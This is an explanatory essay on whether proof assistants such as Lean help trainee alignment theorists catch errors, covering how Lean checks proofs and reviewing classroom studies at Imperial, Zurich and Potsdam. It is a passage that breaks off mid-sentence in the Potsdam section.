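# Proof assistants such as Lean as feedback for training theorists

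## What a proof assistant checks and why trainee theorists might use one

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical proofs in a formal language, and it accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. A person (or, increasingly, an AI system) supplies the argument and the program checks it. *Proof Assistants for Teaching* (Tran Minh, Gonnord and Narboux, 2025) contrasts this with an automatic theorem prover, a black box that takes a statement and returns a verdict on whether it holds. The paper traces proof assistants back to 1968 and the Automath system of the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. Isabelle, Agda and Coq (now Rocq) came later and still have many users. Lean, a newer system that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, has a large following among mathematicians. It is also a programming language, so the same file can contain definitions,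 programs and proofs.

Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual research on how to make AI systems pursue intended goals. People learning to do it write many arguments, often with errors they have no means of seeing. In an experimental subject, a wrong idea eventually produces a wrong prediction, but alignment theorists often have to work without that check. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) discusses the branch of the field that asks what agents are in general, and finds it "hard to even think of how experiments would be relevant" to the work. He writes that its methods are almost exclusively mathematical and that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones to study.

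An anonymous commenter on the essay disagrees, pointing out that humans and present-day AI models are both available for testing a theory of agency. That seems right, but such tests would show whether a theory fits the world, and would seldom reveal a gap between two steps of a proof.

The usual remedy for that kind of mistake is to have someone else read the work, but the field has far more newcomers than senior people able to supervise them. The Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, takes scholars through MATS, a mentoring program for new AI safety researchers. According to the summer 2026 MATS listing, each applicant who wins a place with the group is offered at least an hour a week with a mentor, and two or three hours is not uncommon. An hour is enough to talk through an idea but rarely enough to check ten pages of lemmas line by line. Human readers also fill in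 missing steps from their own knowledge, and they may be less likely to question the word "clearly" when the write-up is fluent and its author sounds sure.

### How Lean gets from a statement to a checked proof

Formalization means rewriting definitions, statements and proofs so that a proof assistant can check them. It starts from an informal statement, the theorem as its author means it, written in ordinary mathematical language. "Three is odd" is an informal statement. To state it in Lean, someone has to type in a definition of "odd". De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, defines a natural number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some natural number k. The formal statement is the typed claim that three is odd, together with every definition it depends on. A proof has to supply a suitable k. Lean accepts a proof with k = 1 but immediately rejects one with k = 2, because 2 · 2 + 1 is five.

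Lean treats every proposition as a type, roughly a category of object, and a proof of the proposition as an object of that type. In its chapter *Propositions and Proofs*, the official textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* describes a proof of "P implies Q" as a function that takes any proof of P and returns a proof of Q. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the right type, which is the same sort of check that stops a programmer from multiplying a number by a street address.

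Hardly anyone writes long proofs by building these objects directly. Users type tactics, commands that each carry out a step of a proof, such as splitting a goal in two. A tactic either fails or succeeds, and a successful one may leave new goals. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, the proof is complete once a tactic succeeds and no goals remain. Throughout, a panel beside the text shows the goal state, which consists of the named assumptions the user can currently use and what is left to prove.

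The tactics assemble a proof object in the background, and the kernel, a small part of Lean that the user has to trust, does the final check on that object. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, lecture notes from MIT, put the kernel at about 8,000 lines of code. Everything outside it can be complicated and unreliable. A faulty tactic, or an AI system guessing at random, may waste the user's time with a baffling error, but whatever it builds still has to pass the kernel's check. Programmers have also written independent checkers, including one in Rust, so that a doubtful user can run the same proof through a second program.

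Most proofs build on earlier results. Lean users can import these, such as facts about prime numbers or integrals, from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Rothgang (2026) reported in *Introduction to Mathlib* that by August 2026 the library had 770 contributors and held 135,000 definitions and 285,000 theorems, many of them generated automatically. De Moura had counted over 250,000 installations of Lean's editor extensions in May.

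### A short proof, and a wrong step

Take the oldest inference in the logic books: if P is true, and P implies Q, then Q is true. Bottoni, Cattaneo and Saçıkara (2025), in *Teaching "Foundations of Mathematics" with the Lean Theorem Prover*, use it to introduce the tactics they taught to first-year students in Zurich. One way to type it, with a complete proof, is this:

```
theorem detach (P Q : Prop) : P → (P → Q) → Q := by
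  intro hP
  intro hImp
  apply hImp
  exact hP
```

The top line is the formal statement. `Prop` is Lean's type of propositions, and the chain of arrows lists the assumptions, so the line says that given P, and given that P implies Q, we can conclude Q. Tactics follow the word `by`, and the goal state changes after each line.

| Line typed | What the user may assume | What is left to prove |
|---|---|---|
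| the statement, ending in `by` | P and Q are propositions | `P → (P → Q) → Q` |
| `intro hP` | also `hP : P` | `(P → Q) → Q` |
| `intro hImp` | also `hImp : P → Q` | `Q` |
| `apply hImp` | the same | `P` |
| `exact hP` | | nothing |

The `intro` tactic does the work of the word "suppose" in a written proof. It takes an assumption out of the goal and gives it a name, so `hP : P` means "hP is a proof of P". After both assumptions are in, the panel looks like this, with the sign ⊢ in front of the thing to prove:

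```
P Q : Prop
hP : P
hImp : P → Q
⊢ Q
```

The next step is the only one that requires thought. The goal is Q, and `hImp` turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, so it is enough to prove P. The tactic `apply hImp` therefore changes the goal from Q to P. The tactic `exact` closes a goal when the user supplies a term that matches it exactly. Here that term is the proof of P, which the user has had since the second line.

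The four commands have built the function `fun hP hImp => hImp hP`, which takes a proof of P and a proof that P implies Q, and applies the second to the first. The kernel checks this function regardless of how the user built it. Since `hImp` turns a proof of P into a proof of Q, and `hP` is a proof of P, `hImp hP` is a proof of Q, as the statement requires.

Suppose instead that the learner forgets `apply` and types `exact hP` while the goal is still Q. The thought behind it is natural enough, since P is true and the implication is sitting right there. Bottoni and colleagues show the error that follows, and in the layout of newer versions of Lean, which *Notes on Lean* illustrates with another example, it comes out as:

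```
Type mismatch
  hP
has type
  P
but is expected to have type
  Q
```

The message means that the learner has offered a proof of P where a proof of Q is needed. It appears at the faulty line moments after the learner types it, and shows both P and Q but not how to get from one to the other. Bottoni and colleagues concede that how much a learner can do with the message depends on experience.

*Proposition world*, a set of beginners' exercises, warns against another common mistake. The learner rightly tries to apply the implication to P, but types `hImp P` instead of `hImp hP`. P is a statement, and `hP` is a proof of it. In ordinary prose, a writer can slip from "P" to "we know that P" without noticing, which can seriously undermine a long argument about what an agent would do under some assumption. Lean rejects this step because the implication needs a proof of P. Lean also stops a learner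 from using an implication backwards. If the goal is P and the learner has proofs of Q and of "P implies Q", `apply hImp` fails because the implication's conclusion is Q. No other tactic can prove P from these two facts alone, since Q can be true while P is false.

If the learner stops early, say after `apply hImp`, Lean reports an error that lists the goals still open, here just P. Typing `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, closes any goal, true or false, and, as Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Tactics* explains, it produces a warning instead of an error. Working theorists can use this to state the lemmas they hope for, put `sorry` under each, and confirm that the main theorem follows from them before proving the lemmas. But it also means that a file that runs without errors may contain no finished proof. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists the axioms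 on which the theorem rests. If the list includes `sorryAx`, the theorem or a result it uses is unfinished.

### What the verdict means

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that when Lean accepts a theorem, its kernel has checked a proof of the statement as typed, and that proof follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Lean has three standard axioms, all of which mathematicians use without comment. The first lets a user treat two propositions as equal when each implies the other. The second lets a user treat objects as equal when a definition deliberately groups them together, as when 2/4 and 1/2 count as one fraction. The third is a form of the axiom of choice, which picks an element from any collection that has one. A theorem that depends on no other axioms is as secure as ordinary mathematics, given its definitions.

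A proof assistant does not accept a step just because it is plausible. If a learner has a proof that x = 3 and the goal is 3 = x, `exact` fails, and the learner has to reverse the equation with another tactic, `symm`. A human marker would not notice the difference. A rejection is therefore much weaker evidence that an argument is wrong than an acceptance is that it is right. The argument may have a gap, or the user may only have written an equation the wrong way round, and a beginner often cannot tell which.

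The same strictness is useful where experienced readers tend to be lenient. Freer and Subramanian observe that side conditions a mathematician would accept without proof on paper become goals that somebody has to prove, and that working through them can expose hidden assumptions. Their example is the formalization of Maryna Viazovska's theorem on the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions. The team had first written a detailed plan in semi-formal mathematics, and a contributor working with AI tools found a missing factor in the plan's statements. The team were specialists working on a published and celebrated proof, so a trainee's private notes are unlikely to be more reliable.

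Lean is also attractive for a field that has not settled on its definitions, because it shows which parts of a proof are affected by a change. Freer and Subramanian report the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that when a user improves a constant in a bound, for instance from 12 to 11, they can change the number in the formal proof and Lean will identify exactly which later lemmas need another look. An alignment theorist who weakens an assumption in a model of an agent has to do the same checking, usually with more lemmas and less certainty about which ones used the assumption. On paper, it is tempting to assume that the rest of the proof still holds.

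All this takes time, sometimes a lot. If Mathlib lacks the background for a theorem, the user has to formalize that too. Freer and Subramanian cite a formalization of de Finetti's theorem, a classical result in probability about random sequences whose order does not matter. It took more than 43,000 lines of Lean, mostly because Mathlib lacked parts of the underlying measure theory. Alignment theory uses a lot of probability, so a newcomer who tries to formalize a result could spend months on the background material. Small lemmas over finite sets are a more sensible place to start.

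Teachers most readily mention quick feedback as a benefit to learners. Tran Minh and colleagues describe a 2005 course on the semantics of programming languages, taught with Coq, whose students found it easier to start writing at a computer that responded instantly than to specify and prove theorems on paper without feedback. Students can also resubmit the same lemma many times in an evening without burdening a teacher. The survey found relatively few studies of whether the skill carries over to proofs written on paper.

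### Four questions that are easy to merge

Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the learner understands the proof, or whether the theorem was worth proving. Even the validity check can be bypassed by a careless or dishonest user.

Lean's kernel cannot check statement fidelity, which is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. It has only the statement as typed, and Lean ignores any comment explaining what the author meant. Freer and Subramanian give an example from Mathlib that would mislead most newcomers. The library states the familiar rule that the derivative of x^p is p · x^(p−1) for all real x and p, with no conditions. On paper that is false. When p = 1/2, the function is the square root, whose graph is vertical at zero, so it has no derivative there. The Lean version is still a correct theorem because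 Mathlib's derivative function returns 0 wherever no derivative exists, and by a similar convention the right-hand side is also 0 there. Someone who read the theorem in the ordinary sense would conclude that the square root is flat at zero. Mathlib also has a version with the missing condition (x is not zero, or p is at least 1), but a user has to know to look for it.

If a library that expert reviewers audit can mislead in this way, a trainee's own definitions of "agent" or "goal" deserve even more suspicion, because nobody else has used them and no textbook describes what they should imply. Rothgang, one of the people building this mathematics, similarly says that a referee would still need to review the definitions in a research paper even when its proofs come certified.

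Even experts can formalize a valid proof without fully understanding it. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help formalizing a theorem of his own about which he still had small doubts. Johan Commelin led the team that did it, with only minor corrections to the argument, and by de Moura's account they verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it. This was a remarkable success for research, but the same lack of understanding would be worrying in a student, and AI systems have made it easy to complete a proof this way. De Moura also mentions two mathematicians, Alexeev and Mixon, who settled a problem with a $1,000 prize and had ChatGPT write the Lean proof. A trainee can now get many exercises done the same way and learn nothing from them. Bottoni and colleagues turned off AI code suggestions during their sessions with students because the suggestions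 made some of the exercises too simple.

A proof assistant does not check whether a theorem is worth proving. Lean's kernel accepts 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as a deep result. A theorem about agents might be valid, faithfully stated and perfectly understood, and still describe a kind of agent that no AI system will ever resemble. This is the main complaint of the anonymous commenter on Altair's essay, who fears that theorists can go on proving lemmas with complete certainty while losing touch with the real world. Another commenter, aysja, replied that Turing machines and information theory came out of this kind of first-principles thinking. Lean can't settle that disagreement, but it could free up some of a mentor's weekly hour to discuss it if the student has already found the dropped factors and missing cases.

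## First-year students in Britain: the Natural Number Game and Lean workshops

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, could try Lean on the roughly 250 new students who took his introductory course on proof each autumn. He had taught the course since 2016. In the slides of a talk, *The future of mathematics?* (2019), he writes that his job is to "teach the undergraduates what a proof is".

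One of Buzzard's props for teaching equivalence relations is a set of about 100 coloured plastic shapes. As he explains in *When will computers prove theorems?* (2020), he calls two shapes equivalent if they have the same colour, and the class can see at once that the red group and the blue group have no shape in common. This is only one example, and a proof has to reach the same conclusion for every equivalence relation, in elementary steps from the rules of logic and the axioms. Buzzard compares writing a proof to solving a Sudoku. A wrong guess in pen is hard to fix, but an app lets the player try an idea and undo it, and he thought Lean could do the same for proofs.

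His second reason was worry about errors in published mathematics. According to *Formalising Undergraduate Mathematics* (2020), he toured Britain in 2018 with a talk about holes in the literature and persuaded few of his colleagues. Some told him that the experts were handling the problem, and others said that mathematics was about ideas. Undergraduates were far more receptive.

### Thursday evenings at Imperial

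In September 2017 Buzzard started a blog and emailed the incoming students, telling them to come to a weekly evening meeting where they would do their mathematics in Lean. Fifty undergraduates came, and the club became the Xena Project. Buzzard was barely ahead of them, as he admits in *Using Lean with undergraduate mathematicians* (2019). Before they arrived, he had tried the first question on his first problem sheet, which asked whether x² − 3x + 2 = 0 implies x = 1. It does not, because x = 2 is also a solution. To finish that answer in Lean, he had to prove that 2² − 3 · 2 + 2 = 0 and that 2 ≠ 1 for real numbers, but he couldn't prove either. When he asked for help online, experienced users told him that it was hard and suggested a tactic that nobody had written yet.

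Expanding (a + b)³ in Lean was close to impossible that autumn. The expansion takes one line on paper, but Buzzard estimated that it takes at least 30 from the axioms, mostly to move brackets and reorder terms. Mario Carneiro, a computer scientist, later wrote tactics that solve both kinds of problem with a single word.

About eight students were still coming regularly by Christmas, and Buzzard later counted two from that first year who had stayed. In 2018 Imperial gave him £35,000, which paid for summer projects and for an education researcher, Athina Thoma, to observe his lectures and the club. Seventy students came to the first meeting that October. By January the core of new members was six first-years and one second-year. Those who stayed often became very good, and several added work to Mathlib.

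Buzzard reports that students seemed to like it when he wrote Lean live in lectures, but many could not get it to do anything themselves, and some could not even install the library. The syllabus added to the difficulty because it was a collection of small topics, some well suited to Lean (equivalence relations) and others out of reach at the time (sine and cosine). One undergraduate told him they had learned equivalence relations through Lean, but Buzzard decided he did not want to teach the whole course that way.

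Buzzard also found a gap in a proof he had taught many times, that the square root of 2 is irrational, as he describes in aboutlogic's podcast interview *Kevin Buzzard*. The proof needs the fact that if m² is even, then m is even. The usual argument is that if m is odd, then m = 2n + 1 for some n, and squaring this gives another odd number. But "odd" means "not even" in the logic of the argument and "of the form 2n + 1" in the algebra. The proof therefore also has to show that every whole number that is not even has the form 2n + 1, which Buzzard had not noticed until he typed the proof into Lean. This missing lemma is true and easy to prove, but an alignment theorist who uses one word for two definitions of, say, an optimizer may be relying on a lemma that is false or hard to prove.

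### A game built on Peano's axioms

Buzzard writes in *The Natural Number Game*, the slides for a later tutorial, that the students who came on Thursdays had enjoyed proving facts about the natural numbers from first principles. In 2019 he and Mohammad Pedramfar turned that material into a browser game of the same name, which people could play without installing Lean. Imperial's undergraduates debugged the game, and its content matched what the first-years were learning.

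The game starts from Peano's axioms, a short list of rules that specify the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. There is a number 0, and every number n has a successor, written succ n, the next number up. Different numbers have different successors, and 0 is not the successor of any number. By the last axiom, induction, a property holds for every number if it holds for 0 and holds for succ n whenever it holds for n. Buzzard says that the game treats these axioms as God-given and does not try to explain what a number really is.

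Addition comes from two rules, which the game calls `add_zero` and `add_succ`:

- a + 0 = a
- a + succ b = succ (a + b)

The player has to prove everything else about addition, level by level, and can use each proved theorem in later levels. In the source code of *Addition World*, the part of the game that introduces induction, the first level is 0 + n = n and the second moves a successor out from the left of a sum. The third, labelled the boss level, is x + y = y + x. The player must complete the proof to finish a level, and when a proof splits into two goals, must close the first before starting the second. In a review titled *The natural number game*, one player writes that building the numbers from scratch had always seemed annoying and not worth the time, but that the pacing of the levels changed their mind.

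A newcomer may well wonder why 0 + n = n needs a proof at all when n + 0 = n does not. The rules for addition look only at the number on the right. If that number is 0 the first rule applies, and if it is a successor the second does, but when it is an unknown n neither rule says anything. Induction splits the problem into exactly those two cases. This is the solution in the game's own source file, *zero_add*:

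```
induction n with d hd
rw [add_zero]
rfl
rw [add_succ]
rw [hd]
rfl
```

The tactic `rw` (for "rewrite") takes an equation and replaces its left side with its right side wherever the left side occurs in the goal. The tactic `rfl` closes a goal whose two sides are identical.

| Line typed | What the player may assume | Current goal |
|---|---|---|
| the statement | n is a natural number | `0 + n = n` |
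| `induction n with d hd` | nothing new | `0 + 0 = 0` |
| `rw [add_zero]` | nothing new | `0 = 0` |
| `rfl` (first goal closed) | `hd : 0 + d = d` | `0 + succ d = succ d` |
| `rw [add_succ]` | the same | `succ (0 + d) = succ d` |
| `rw [hd]` | the same | `succ d = succ d` |
| `rfl` | | nothing |

The assumption `hd` is the induction hypothesis, and students who half understand induction tend to go wrong over what it allows. A student who thinks of it as "assume the theorem is true" might write on paper, "Assume 0 + n = n. Replace n by n + 1, and we get 0 + (n + 1) = n + 1, as required." This is circular, though it looks like an induction proof and ends on the right line. In the game, the same student will probably type `rw [hd]` as soon as the second goal appears. This fails because the hypothesis concerns one particular number d, and `0 + d` does not occur in `0 + succ d = succ d`. The player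 has to use `add_succ` first, which turns `0 + succ d` into `succ (0 + d)` and so connects the case for d to the case for the next number.

Another student may want to skip induction and rewrite 0 + n as n + 0. But the player can't do this yet, because the rule that allows it is proved later, in the boss level, and its proof uses 0 + n = n. On paper, only the student's memory of what has already been proved prevents this circular argument.

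### Getting through without understanding

The game is less good at catching a student who copies the pattern. In June 2024 a beginner called Jay posted a question about this level, *Explain induction in baby-steps* (2024), on the Lean community's chat server. Jay could see that the `induction` tactic had produced two goals but not why. Carneiro explained that zero and successor are the only ways to build a natural number, so a property that holds for zero and passes from each number to its successor must hold for every natural number. Within about an hour and a quarter of the first post, Jay had finished the remaining levels and wrote, "I think I cheated." The proofs were all valid, but Jay had reused induction as the earlier examples did, without understanding why it worked.

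Sometimes the copied pattern runs out. A player with the username racecar got stuck on the associativity of addition, (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), and asked about it in *Addition World Level 2* (2020). There are three variables to choose from, and racecar chose b because it appears in both pairs of brackets. Lean raised no objection, since induction on b is a legal move. But it puts a successor to the left of a plus sign, where `add_succ` cannot touch it, and racecar reported no error as such, only no way out of the circle. Induction on a has the same trouble. Induction on c puts every successor on the right, and the proof falls out in a few lines. Racecar solved the level two days later, after several people had pointed towards the choice of variable and Buzzard had asked why they had not read the hint. (In the current version associativity comes fourth, by which time the player has a theorem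 for successors on the left, and induction on b works too.)

In *natural number game*, a thread that Patrick Massot began in 2019, the mathematician Alex Best responded to Massot's remark that students "spam" Lean with every tactic they know by suggesting docking points for failed lines. Buzzard had read that penalties make games less popular. A few days earlier, Frédéric Dupuis had tried the levels in a newer version of Lean and was surprised how many he could solve without much thought, by starting an induction, typing `rfl` for the base case and rewriting with whatever lemma came to mind. Massot wants his students to do routine steps without thinking, such as writing "let ε be given" when a goal begins "for all ε". But he complained that this works too well in Lean and that students then have trouble doing it on paper.

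Gihan Marasingha and colleagues at Exeter came to a similar view. In Marasingha's slides, *exlean* (2021), they credit the game with making Lean more manageable and report that some students loved Lean and others did not. They also warn that tactics can be too helpful, because a student can write a proof without understanding it. They advise teaching a topic informally first and in Lean later.

Finishing a level is decent evidence that a student can use the tactics, but rather poor evidence that they could explain induction to someone else. A mentor could check their understanding in a couple of minutes by asking why the variable had to be c.

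### Thirty-six proofs about abundant numbers

In *Learning about Proof with the Theorem Prover LEAN*, Thoma and Iannone (2021) examined whether any of this improves students' ordinary written proofs. They followed a first-year proof module with 300 students and voluntary evening Lean workshops at what they call a research-intensive university in the UK. They thank Buzzard and the students in their acknowledgements. The professor had written the weekly exercises so that students could do them either with pen and paper or in Lean. Thoma and Iannone counted only students who came to the workshops consistently as Lean users, and put those who had stopped after one or two in the other group.

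Towards the end of term, Thoma interviewed 37 volunteers and gave them proofs to write by hand while thinking aloud. The paper analyses one task, which 36 of them attempted (7 Lean users and 29 others). The task used two definitions that the researchers expected to be unfamiliar, so that nobody could recite a proof from memory. A number n is perfect if its divisors, including n itself, add up to 2n, and abundant if they add up to more. For example, 6 is perfect because 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. The students had to decide whether the following statement is true, and prove it if so: if n is perfect, then kn is abundant for any natural number k.

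The claim that kn is abundant whenever n is perfect fails for k = 1, because kn is then n itself, which is perfect and not abundant. Interviewers asked the students who spotted this to prove the claim for k greater than 1. Multiplying each divisor of n by k gives divisors of kn that add up to k times 2n, or 2kn. Since k is greater than 1, none of these is 1, but 1 also divides kn. The divisors of kn therefore add up to at least 2kn + 1, which is more than 2kn. With n = 6 and k = 2, the multiplied divisors are 2, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 24, and including 1 brings the sum to at least 25.

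The two authors and a pure mathematician who knew nothing of the project's background scored the proofs independently.

| Score | Lean users (7) | Other students (29) |
|---|---|---|
| 4: complete, well organized and valid | 3 | 4 |
| 3: valid with minor inaccuracies | 3 | 3 |
| 2: incomplete or invalid, good progress | 0 | 5 |
| 1: some steps, no progress | 1 | 16 |
| 0: not attempted | 0 | 1 |

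Six of the seven Lean users produced a valid proof, compared with seven of the other 29 students. Thoma and Iannone draw no conclusion from this difference because the Lean users had spent more time on mathematics and had received more informal teaching. Instead, they compared proofs with the same score and found two features that appeared consistently in the Lean users' proofs but only occasionally in the others.

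The first feature was precise writing. Lean users wrote in full sentences, introduced their symbols before using them and stated what kind of object each one was. Laura (all the names are pseudonyms) switched to a new letter for the divisors of kn so that a reader would not confuse them with the divisors of n. Nataly, who did not use Lean and got the same score, wrote a chain of equalities and inequalities without any words. The second was explicitly dividing the proof into sub-goals. Leonardo split his into lemmas and treated k = 1 as a separate case. Nathan, who did not use Lean and got the same top score, restricted k to values above 1 without writing that the statement fails at 1. His proof is correct, but a reader has to work out why he restricted k.

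Both habits resemble what Lean requires of its users, so they plausibly came from using it. A later comparison in Zurich used the same criteria on other students.

Luke, the seventh Lean user, rewrote the definitions carefully, then tried to invent notation for every combination of divisors. He used the Iverson bracket, which equals 1 when a condition holds and 0 when it does not. He never finished, and he did not try a single example. Nathan spent a good while working out cases such as 6 and 28 before he wrote anything down, and that seems to be how he found the proof.

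### Why self-selection matters here

The students chose whether to attend the workshops, which weakens the finding a good deal. Students who spend Thursday evenings on extra mathematics may already write carefully, or may learn to from the professor and the other keen students. Either would produce the same difference without Lean.

Thoma and Iannone checked whether the Lean users were already stronger students. In a test in the second week of term, the Lean users averaged 7.8 and the others 7.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. Thoma and Iannone conclude that they can "reasonably exclude" that the Lean users started out as higher achievers. That conclusion seems too strong to base on one early test. The comparison included only 18 Lean users, so it could easily have missed a real difference, and a test mark is a poor measure of motivation or tidiness. The Lean users did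 better in the final exam even after adjusting for the early test, but group membership accounted for only about 6% of the variation in marks, and the extra hours of mathematics could also explain that.

The samples are also very small. The comparison of valid proofs covers six students in one group and seven in the other, all of whom had also volunteered for an interview. Thoma had asked the students about their use of Lean and did most of the coding of their proofs, so she knew which group each student belonged to. The paper acknowledges most of these limits and calls for a study in which Lean is compulsory. Its results support a reasonable guess that Lean encourages explicit, well-divided proofs in students who take to it. They cannot show how large the effect is, or whether it would occur in students required to use Lean.

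Trainee alignment theorists are also self-selected, and many are more like the seven than the 29. The results are more relevant to them in one respect, because they are the sort of people who might persist. But this similarity doesn't show that Lean, rather than persistence, made the difference.

### What students said about it

*Interactive theorem provers for university mathematics* (Iannone and Thoma, 2023), a companion paper, reports what students from the same kind of module thought of Lean. It draws on 99 anonymous questionnaires and the opening minutes of 37 interviews at a university in the South of England. Only 18 of the 300 students attended the workshops regularly. Although the professor had shown Lean in compulsory lectures, 43 of the 99 questionnaire respondents said they were not at all familiar with it.

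On a questionnaire that let students tick several reasons for not engaging, 49 chose lack of time, 23 difficulty with the language and 14 lack of interest. Complaints about syntax recur throughout the written comments. One student found Lean "just like talking math in French", and another said that knowing other programming languages did not help at all. At least eight students saw no connection between writing Lean and writing a proof on paper, and one of them preferred to spend the time on mathematics problems. Some of these difficulties arose because the Natural Number Game did not exist yet and the main written guide was a manual that the professor himself thought hard to follow.

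Students who got further, and some who only watched, often talked about rigour. Some said they now saw why even obvious facts need a proof. "Lean doesn't take any handwaving," said Luke. He had proved a result about greatest common divisors on paper for positive integers, but when he typed it into Lean, he found that he didn't need that restriction and could prove it for all integers. Larry said he now noticed special cases in his written proofs, such as the prime 2 when he had assumed a prime was odd. These are self-reports from enthusiasts, but both are specific and describe a student finding a fault in his own work.

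They also had reservations. Larry tended to prove whatever the screen showed next, and said that "sometimes I don't see the whole picture of the proof". He also wondered about the effect of having a program check proofs: "Maybe it doesn't make us better at identifying false proofs". But he thought it did make them better at going through a proof and repairing it. Luke had noticed that he solved problems more slowly when he tried to make everything rigorous from the start than when he guessed first and tidied up afterwards. If he is the Luke of the abundant-numbers task, as the shared pseudonym suggests, his observation is a good explanation of why his proof there failed.

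Buzzard was once convinced that Lean could help weak students with basic questions about, for example, equivalence relations. By the time the first study came out, he no longer believed this. He wrote in *Thoma-Iannone paper on teaching with Lean* (2021) that expecting these students to learn the course and a hard programming language together was "really not a viable way to proceed".

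## Zurich and Potsdam: whether the skill carries over to proofs on paper

Alignment theorists, like other mathematicians, mostly read and write proofs in prose. A learner who practices in Lean therefore needs transfer, meaning that the skill carries over to proofs on paper. Thoma and Iannone looked for transfer in a single task about abundant numbers. At the University of Zurich, Bottoni and colleagues applied the same criteria to other students and could also compare homework and exam marks across a whole class.

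### Five volunteers in Zurich

Of the 78 students on the first-year course "Foundations of Mathematics", 12 showed interest in extra sessions with Lean. Seven came, and two later dropped out. The remaining five met the researchers for 45 minutes a week over a semester. The researchers held ten of the eleven planned sessions, with attendance of about 80%. In each session, they introduced the tactics and Mathlib theorems that the students needed for the course's exercise sheets, and gave them much of the time to work alone.

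On the first exercise sheet, the Lean students averaged 18.7 points out of 20 and about 35 other students averaged 18.2. In the final exam, the Lean students averaged 46 out of 60 and the others 34.9. (The exam figure covers 52 other students, because the homework averages leave out those with missing sheets.)

Bottoni and colleagues ran two significance tests on the exam marks. A t-test, which compares averages, gave a p-value of 0.006, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about six times in a thousand if the two groups had the same true average. The Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the students' ranking, gave 0.04. Both values are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

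The researchers also interviewed the five Lean students and four others, and asked them to prove four statements by hand. They scored each proof from 0 to 2 on six criteria, such as the use of definitions and the structure of the argument, for a maximum of 48 points. The Lean students averaged 28.8 and the others 24. Here the two tests gave p-values of 0.49 and 0.54, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time.

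### Lean or extra teaching

There is little evidence that the groups started at the same level, which weakens an exam result that looks impressive. The median mark on the first sheet was 19 out of 20 in both groups. A sheet on which nearly everyone scores close to full marks cannot separate strong students from average ones the way the exam could.

The five were also volunteers, and they had ten extra lessons in a very small group on the same exercises that the whole class had to hand in. They pulled ahead of the others on the third, fourth and fifth sheets, by up to 2.9 points. Weekly help with the homework would probably have produced the same lead without Lean.

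Another weakness of the interviews is that the people who taught the Lean students also scored them. Bottoni and colleagues admit that they sometimes stretched the criteria, for instance when a student wrote a definition incorrectly but seemed to understand it in conversation. They also noticed that the students who had not used Lean were more nervous, possibly because they had never met the interviewer.

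One student in the Lean group, Ladina (all names in the study are pseudonyms), already had a degree in computer science, had formalized mathematics in Lean before, and by the researchers' account knew more about Lean than they did. They gave her extra one-to-one meetings with harder problems. She had the highest interview score of all, 39. Without her, the Lean average drops from 28.8 to 26.25, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 4.8 points to 2.25.

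| Interview question (12 points each) | Lean (5) | Lean without Ladina (4) | Others (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not (p or q)" equals "not p and not q", without a truth table | 4.8 | 3.75 | 4 |
| a(b + c) = ab + ac, from the axioms | 8 | 7.75 | 4.5 |
| Congruence modulo 3 is an equivalence relation | 8.4 | 8 | 7.75 |
| Unions and intersections of families of sets | 7.6 | 6.75 | 7.75 |
| Total | 28.8 | 26.25 | 24 |

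The rest of the gap comes entirely from the question on a(b + c) = ab + ac. On the other three questions combined, the four remaining Lean students were one point behind. The researchers had expected the logic question to favor Lean users, but only Ladina solved it in the intended way.

The exception makes sense, because a(b + c) = ab + ac is the kind of statement that players prove in the Natural Number Game, which the Lean students had used. Niculin, who had not used Lean, tried induction on all three variables. This is decent evidence that practice with induction in Lean helps with a very similar induction on paper, but little evidence that it helps with other kinds of proof.

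The exam gap is harder to dismiss because Ladina's mark alone cannot explain it. Bottoni and colleagues do not list individual marks, but they give the variance, a measure of spread, which limits how far one student can have raised the average. The other four students must have averaged at least 43, more than eight points above the rest of the class. Self-selection and extra teaching can still explain the gap.

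The students' written and spoken comments are also mixed. One Lean user said they had learned from Lean to begin standard proofs mechanically, "almost like mathematical muscle memory". The student had expected this to save time in the exam, but it didn't. Most of the time went on algebra and sums, which the student was used to leaving to `simp`, a tactic that simplifies expressions automatically.

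The researchers had also expected Lean users to stop reusing the letters in a statement for new objects. For example, if a − b = 3k, then b − a = 3(−k), so a student showing that b − a is also a multiple of 3 must write the new multiplier as −k or give it a new letter. Students in both groups had trouble with this, and Bottoni and colleagues conclude that eliminating such mistakes would require more time with Lean.

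A better study would also start with volunteers, but would give them a pretest hard enough to spread out their scores and then assign them to groups at random. Two groups would have the same teachers, hours and exercises, but one would work in Lean and the other on paper. At the end, everyone would write proofs on paper, to be graded by markers who did not know which group each student was in. A third group, working on paper with a tutor at hand to check each step, would help show whether any benefit came from Lean's formal language or just from quick feedback. If scores varied as much as they did in the Zurich interviews, researchers would need roughly 60 students per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 4.8 points.

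### Potsdam: small steps from Coq to a textbook proof

The Zurich researchers hoped that the skill would carry over by itself, but others had already found that it often doesn't. In 2016, a course at the University of Hamburg taught computer science students to prove theorems in Coq first and on paper afterwards. *Learning how to Prove* (Böhne and Kreitz, 2018) reports that the students did very well in Coq but did worse the less an exam question resembled it. For a theorem of arithmetic, they earned 78% of the marks for the Coq proof but only 53% for a textbook version of the same proof. When they had to write a textbook proof from scratch, they earned 38%.

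Böhne and Kreitz concluded that students need to be taught separately how to move from proofs in a proof assistant to proofs in prose, and tried this out at the University of Potsdam in September 2017. In their view, a few students can make the move unaided, but the rest need intermediate steps. They used three styles of writing as these steps, each less formal than the one before.

The students begin by commenting on a finished Coq proof line by line, writing a precise sentence next to every command with phrases from a list. Take the theorem that if some object has property P or some object has property Q, then some object has P or Q. One comment might read "Let P and Q be properties", and in the next the student might state what they are now assuming.

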